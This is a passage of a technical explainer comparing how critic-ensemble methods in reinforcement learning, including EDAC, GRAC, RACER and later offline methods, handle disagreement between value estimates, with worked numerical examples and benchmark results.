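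One method makes critics more different by giving them different slopes with respect to the action. The true value has only one slope at each action, so this deliberately makes some critics wrong. The method sacrifices accuracy near the data so that taking the minimum lowers value estimates more away from it.

The penalty can also leave a gap. An and colleagues wanted to increase the disagreement in whichever direction it was smallest, but computing that during training was too expensive. Instead, they increased the total over all directions, which for slopes of length 1 equals

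1 − (length of the average slope)².

Suppose four critics evaluate a robot with two motors. Two have slopes of (0.28, 0.96) and two have slopes of (0.28, −0.96). The average slope is (0.28, 0), so the total variance of the slopes is 0.92 out of a possible 1. But the critics disagree only about motor 2, so taking the minimum subtracts nothing when the actor uses more of motor 1.

With the penalty, EDAC averaged 85.2 on the 18 datasets, about the same as SAC-N, but used far fewer critics. On the Hopper tasks where SAC-N had needed 200 to 500 critics, EDAC needed fewer than 50. A thousand updates took 31 seconds instead of 44, and memory use fell from 5.1 to 1.8 gigabytes.

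The benefit of giving the critics different slopes was larger in a task where a robotic hand learned to turn a pen from only 25 human demonstrations. SAC-N, a plain ensemble, scored 9.5, below the 25.8 from imitating the demonstrations. EDAC, which also makes the critics' slopes differ, scored 52.1.

An and colleagues measured how far each policy's actions were from the recorded ones, and both of their methods, including EDAC, chose from a wider range than Conservative Q-learning. This suggests that EDAC does more than keep the policy close to the data. The critics' disagreement evidently ruled out some unfamiliar actions but not others. This is the best evidence that changing how critics differ can help an actor avoid errors. It doesn't show that the shared error became smaller, because a larger deduction at unfamiliar actions would have the same effect.

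### Pulling the critics together

Shao and colleagues tried to close the gap between twin critics after seeing that Q₁'s estimates were far higher than Q₂'s. Their algorithm, GRAC, starts from the actor's next action, which tends to have a high Q₁ value. It then samples 256 actions around that one, keeps the five with the highest Q₂ values, and samples again around those to find an action with a high Q₂ value. For each of the two actions, it takes the minimum of the critics' estimates, and it uses the higher minimum in the target.

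In the next example, both actions have a true value of 100.

| Next action | Q₁ | Q₂ | Minimum | Error of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor's choice | 112 | 96 | 96 | −4 |
| Found by searching Q₂ | 103 | 110 | 103 | +3 |

Clipped double Q-learning would use 96 as its target, while GRAC would use 103. Given the same critics and the same action from the actor, GRAC's target is never lower than that of clipped double Q-learning, so it reduces underestimation. But GRAC's search also adds another chance of selecting an action that both critics overrate.

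With this target, the average difference between Q₁ and Q₂ on Ant stayed near zero, while the variant with the ordinary minimum had diverged. Shao and colleagues also tried training the actor on the minimum of both critics, as SAC does, but kept the ordinary target. This version did slightly better than GRAC on Hopper and Walker2d but worse on HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid.

GRAC's advantage on the harder tasks may come from its search rather than from having more similar critics. The search also finds better next actions, which makes the target more like the value of the best policy, and GRAC uses the same search to choose its actions during training.

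Wu and colleagues penalize the gap directly. Their method, RACER, adds this term to the critics' loss when training a robot against an adversary:

λ (Q₁ − Q₂)² / (4S),

where S is the average size of the estimates. They argue that large gaps make the targets too low. The table gives their average scores under changed physical conditions, over five training runs, for different strengths λ.

| λ | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | Cartpole |
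|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 214 | 93 | 233 | 295 |
| 0.00001 | 239 | 67 | 232 | 294 |
| 0.0001 | 264 | 132 | 241 | 301 |
| 0.001 | 205 | 88 | 221 | 285 |
| 0.01 | 216 | 122 | 240 | 298 |

A penalty strength (λ) of 0.0001 did best on all four tasks, but the pattern is hard to explain as an effect of the penalty. Scores fell on every task when λ rose to 0.001, then recovered at 0.01. The runs also varied a lot. On Walker, a λ of 0.0001 scored 50 points higher than no penalty, about 1.7 times the standard error, and on Hopper its standard deviation was larger than its average score.

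A further doubt is that, if the code matches the published formula, the penalty should have had almost no effect on the gap between the critics' estimates. Both critics already learn from the same target, and the ordinary squared loss pulls their estimates together with a strength of 2 per unit of gap. Differentiating the penalty shows that it adds λ/S to this strength. For λ = 0.0001 and estimates averaging 100, the pull rises from 2 to 2.000001. Even with estimates averaging 1, it would rise by only 0.005%.

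RACER showed smaller gaps than the method it builds on, but that comparison used the full system, which also makes the adversary gentler when the robot is close to falling. A gentler adversary could reduce disagreement on its own.

### Whether the two remedies conflict

A larger gap between the two critics' estimates always lowers their minimum relative to their average. Whether this helps depends on the existing error. In offline learning, critics can greatly overestimate unfamiliar actions, so more disagreement about those actions is useful. In online learning, the minimum is usually too low on average, so a smaller gap can bring the targets closer to the true values. EDAC's success offline and GRAC's success online are therefore compatible.

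The effect of a gap between the critics also depends on whether the gap is constant or varies between actions. Suppose Q₁ is on average 20 above Q₂, and the difference varies between actions with a standard deviation of 5. Q₂ is then almost always lower, so the minimum is nearly the same as Q₂ alone, and Q₁ adds almost nothing even though the two estimates are far apart. If the average difference is removed and the variation stays, each critic is lower on about half of the actions and can correct the other. The minimum is then on average about 2 below the mean of the two estimates, instead of 10.

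An ideal method would remove the constant difference and keep the variation, but Wu and colleagues' penalty doesn't distinguish between them. In this example, the average squared gap is 20² + 5² = 425, and a strong enough penalty would shrink both parts.

Kuznetsov and colleagues found that critics don't have to drift apart in one direction. They counted how many of the highest predictions, which TQC drops, came from each critic. With two critics, one supplied about 65% and the other 35% in a typical state, but the shares were almost equal when averaged over the replay buffer, so neither critic was consistently higher. TQC trains its actor on the average of all the critics, whereas the version of GRAC that diverged trained its actor on Q₁. This supports Shao and colleagues' explanation that favoring one critic causes the one-sided gap, although the two systems differ in other ways.

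A large gap between the critics can also destabilize training. Both critics learn from the same target, so if their estimates differ by 1,000, at least one must be 500 or more away from the target. Errors that large produce large, erratic updates. Reducing the gap could therefore improve returns even if it left the critics' shared errors unchanged.

### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Recent offline methods still use large ensembles and diversity penalties, often together with other safeguards. *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* (Zheng, 2025) combines 10 or 20 critics with EDAC's penalty, which pushes the critics towards different slopes, and a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Removing the ensemble clearly lowered performance, but 20 critics were not always better than 10. Of the three penalty strengths Zheng tried (0, 1 and 5), 1 was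 the most reliable.

The same experiments suggest that EDAC is sensitive to training time. In Zheng's reproduction, it scored 3.4 on expert HalfCheetah data after a million updates, while An and colleagues reported 106.8. EDAC's developers recommend three million updates, so the shorter training may explain much of the difference.

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* changes how the critics' estimates are combined. An ordinary minimum takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, which can give a policy a lower value than any critic does. Suppose one critic values left at 100 and right at 60, and another values them at 70 and 90. The separate minimums are 70 and 60, so a policy that picks each action half the time gets a value of 65, although both critics value it at 80. The paper avoids this by considering the estimates for all actions together. One version uses the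 critic that gives the whole policy the lowest value. Another uses an ellipsoid, a region around the critics' average whose shape reflects how their estimates vary together.

The gains were largest with little data. On a spacecraft-landing task learned from 1,000 recorded steps, the ordinary minimum scored 69 and the ellipsoid scored 97. With 100,000 steps, the scores were 98 and 104. An ellipsoid that covered 90% of the critics' estimates generally did better than one that covered them all, probably because it excluded the most extreme critics. None of these methods removes an error that all the critics share.

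The paper also warns that estimates trained towards one target can collapse into a single value. One of its versions prevents this by including the output of a fixed random network in every estimate. The trainable part learns to compensate for this output where there are data, but some disagreement remains elsewhere. This version uses one main network instead of an ensemble and scored 97 and 107 on the same two landing datasets.

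Other methods recognize unfamiliar actions without relying on disagreement between critics. *Beyond Penalization* adds noise to an action and uses a network trained on the dataset to restore the original. A large restoration error marks the action as unfamiliar. A second model then predicts the state the action would lead to, and the method lowers the action's value only if that state is unfamiliar or looks worse than the one the best recorded alternative would lead to. The restoration check doesn't use the critics, so it can flag an unfamiliar action even when every critic gives it the same inflated value.
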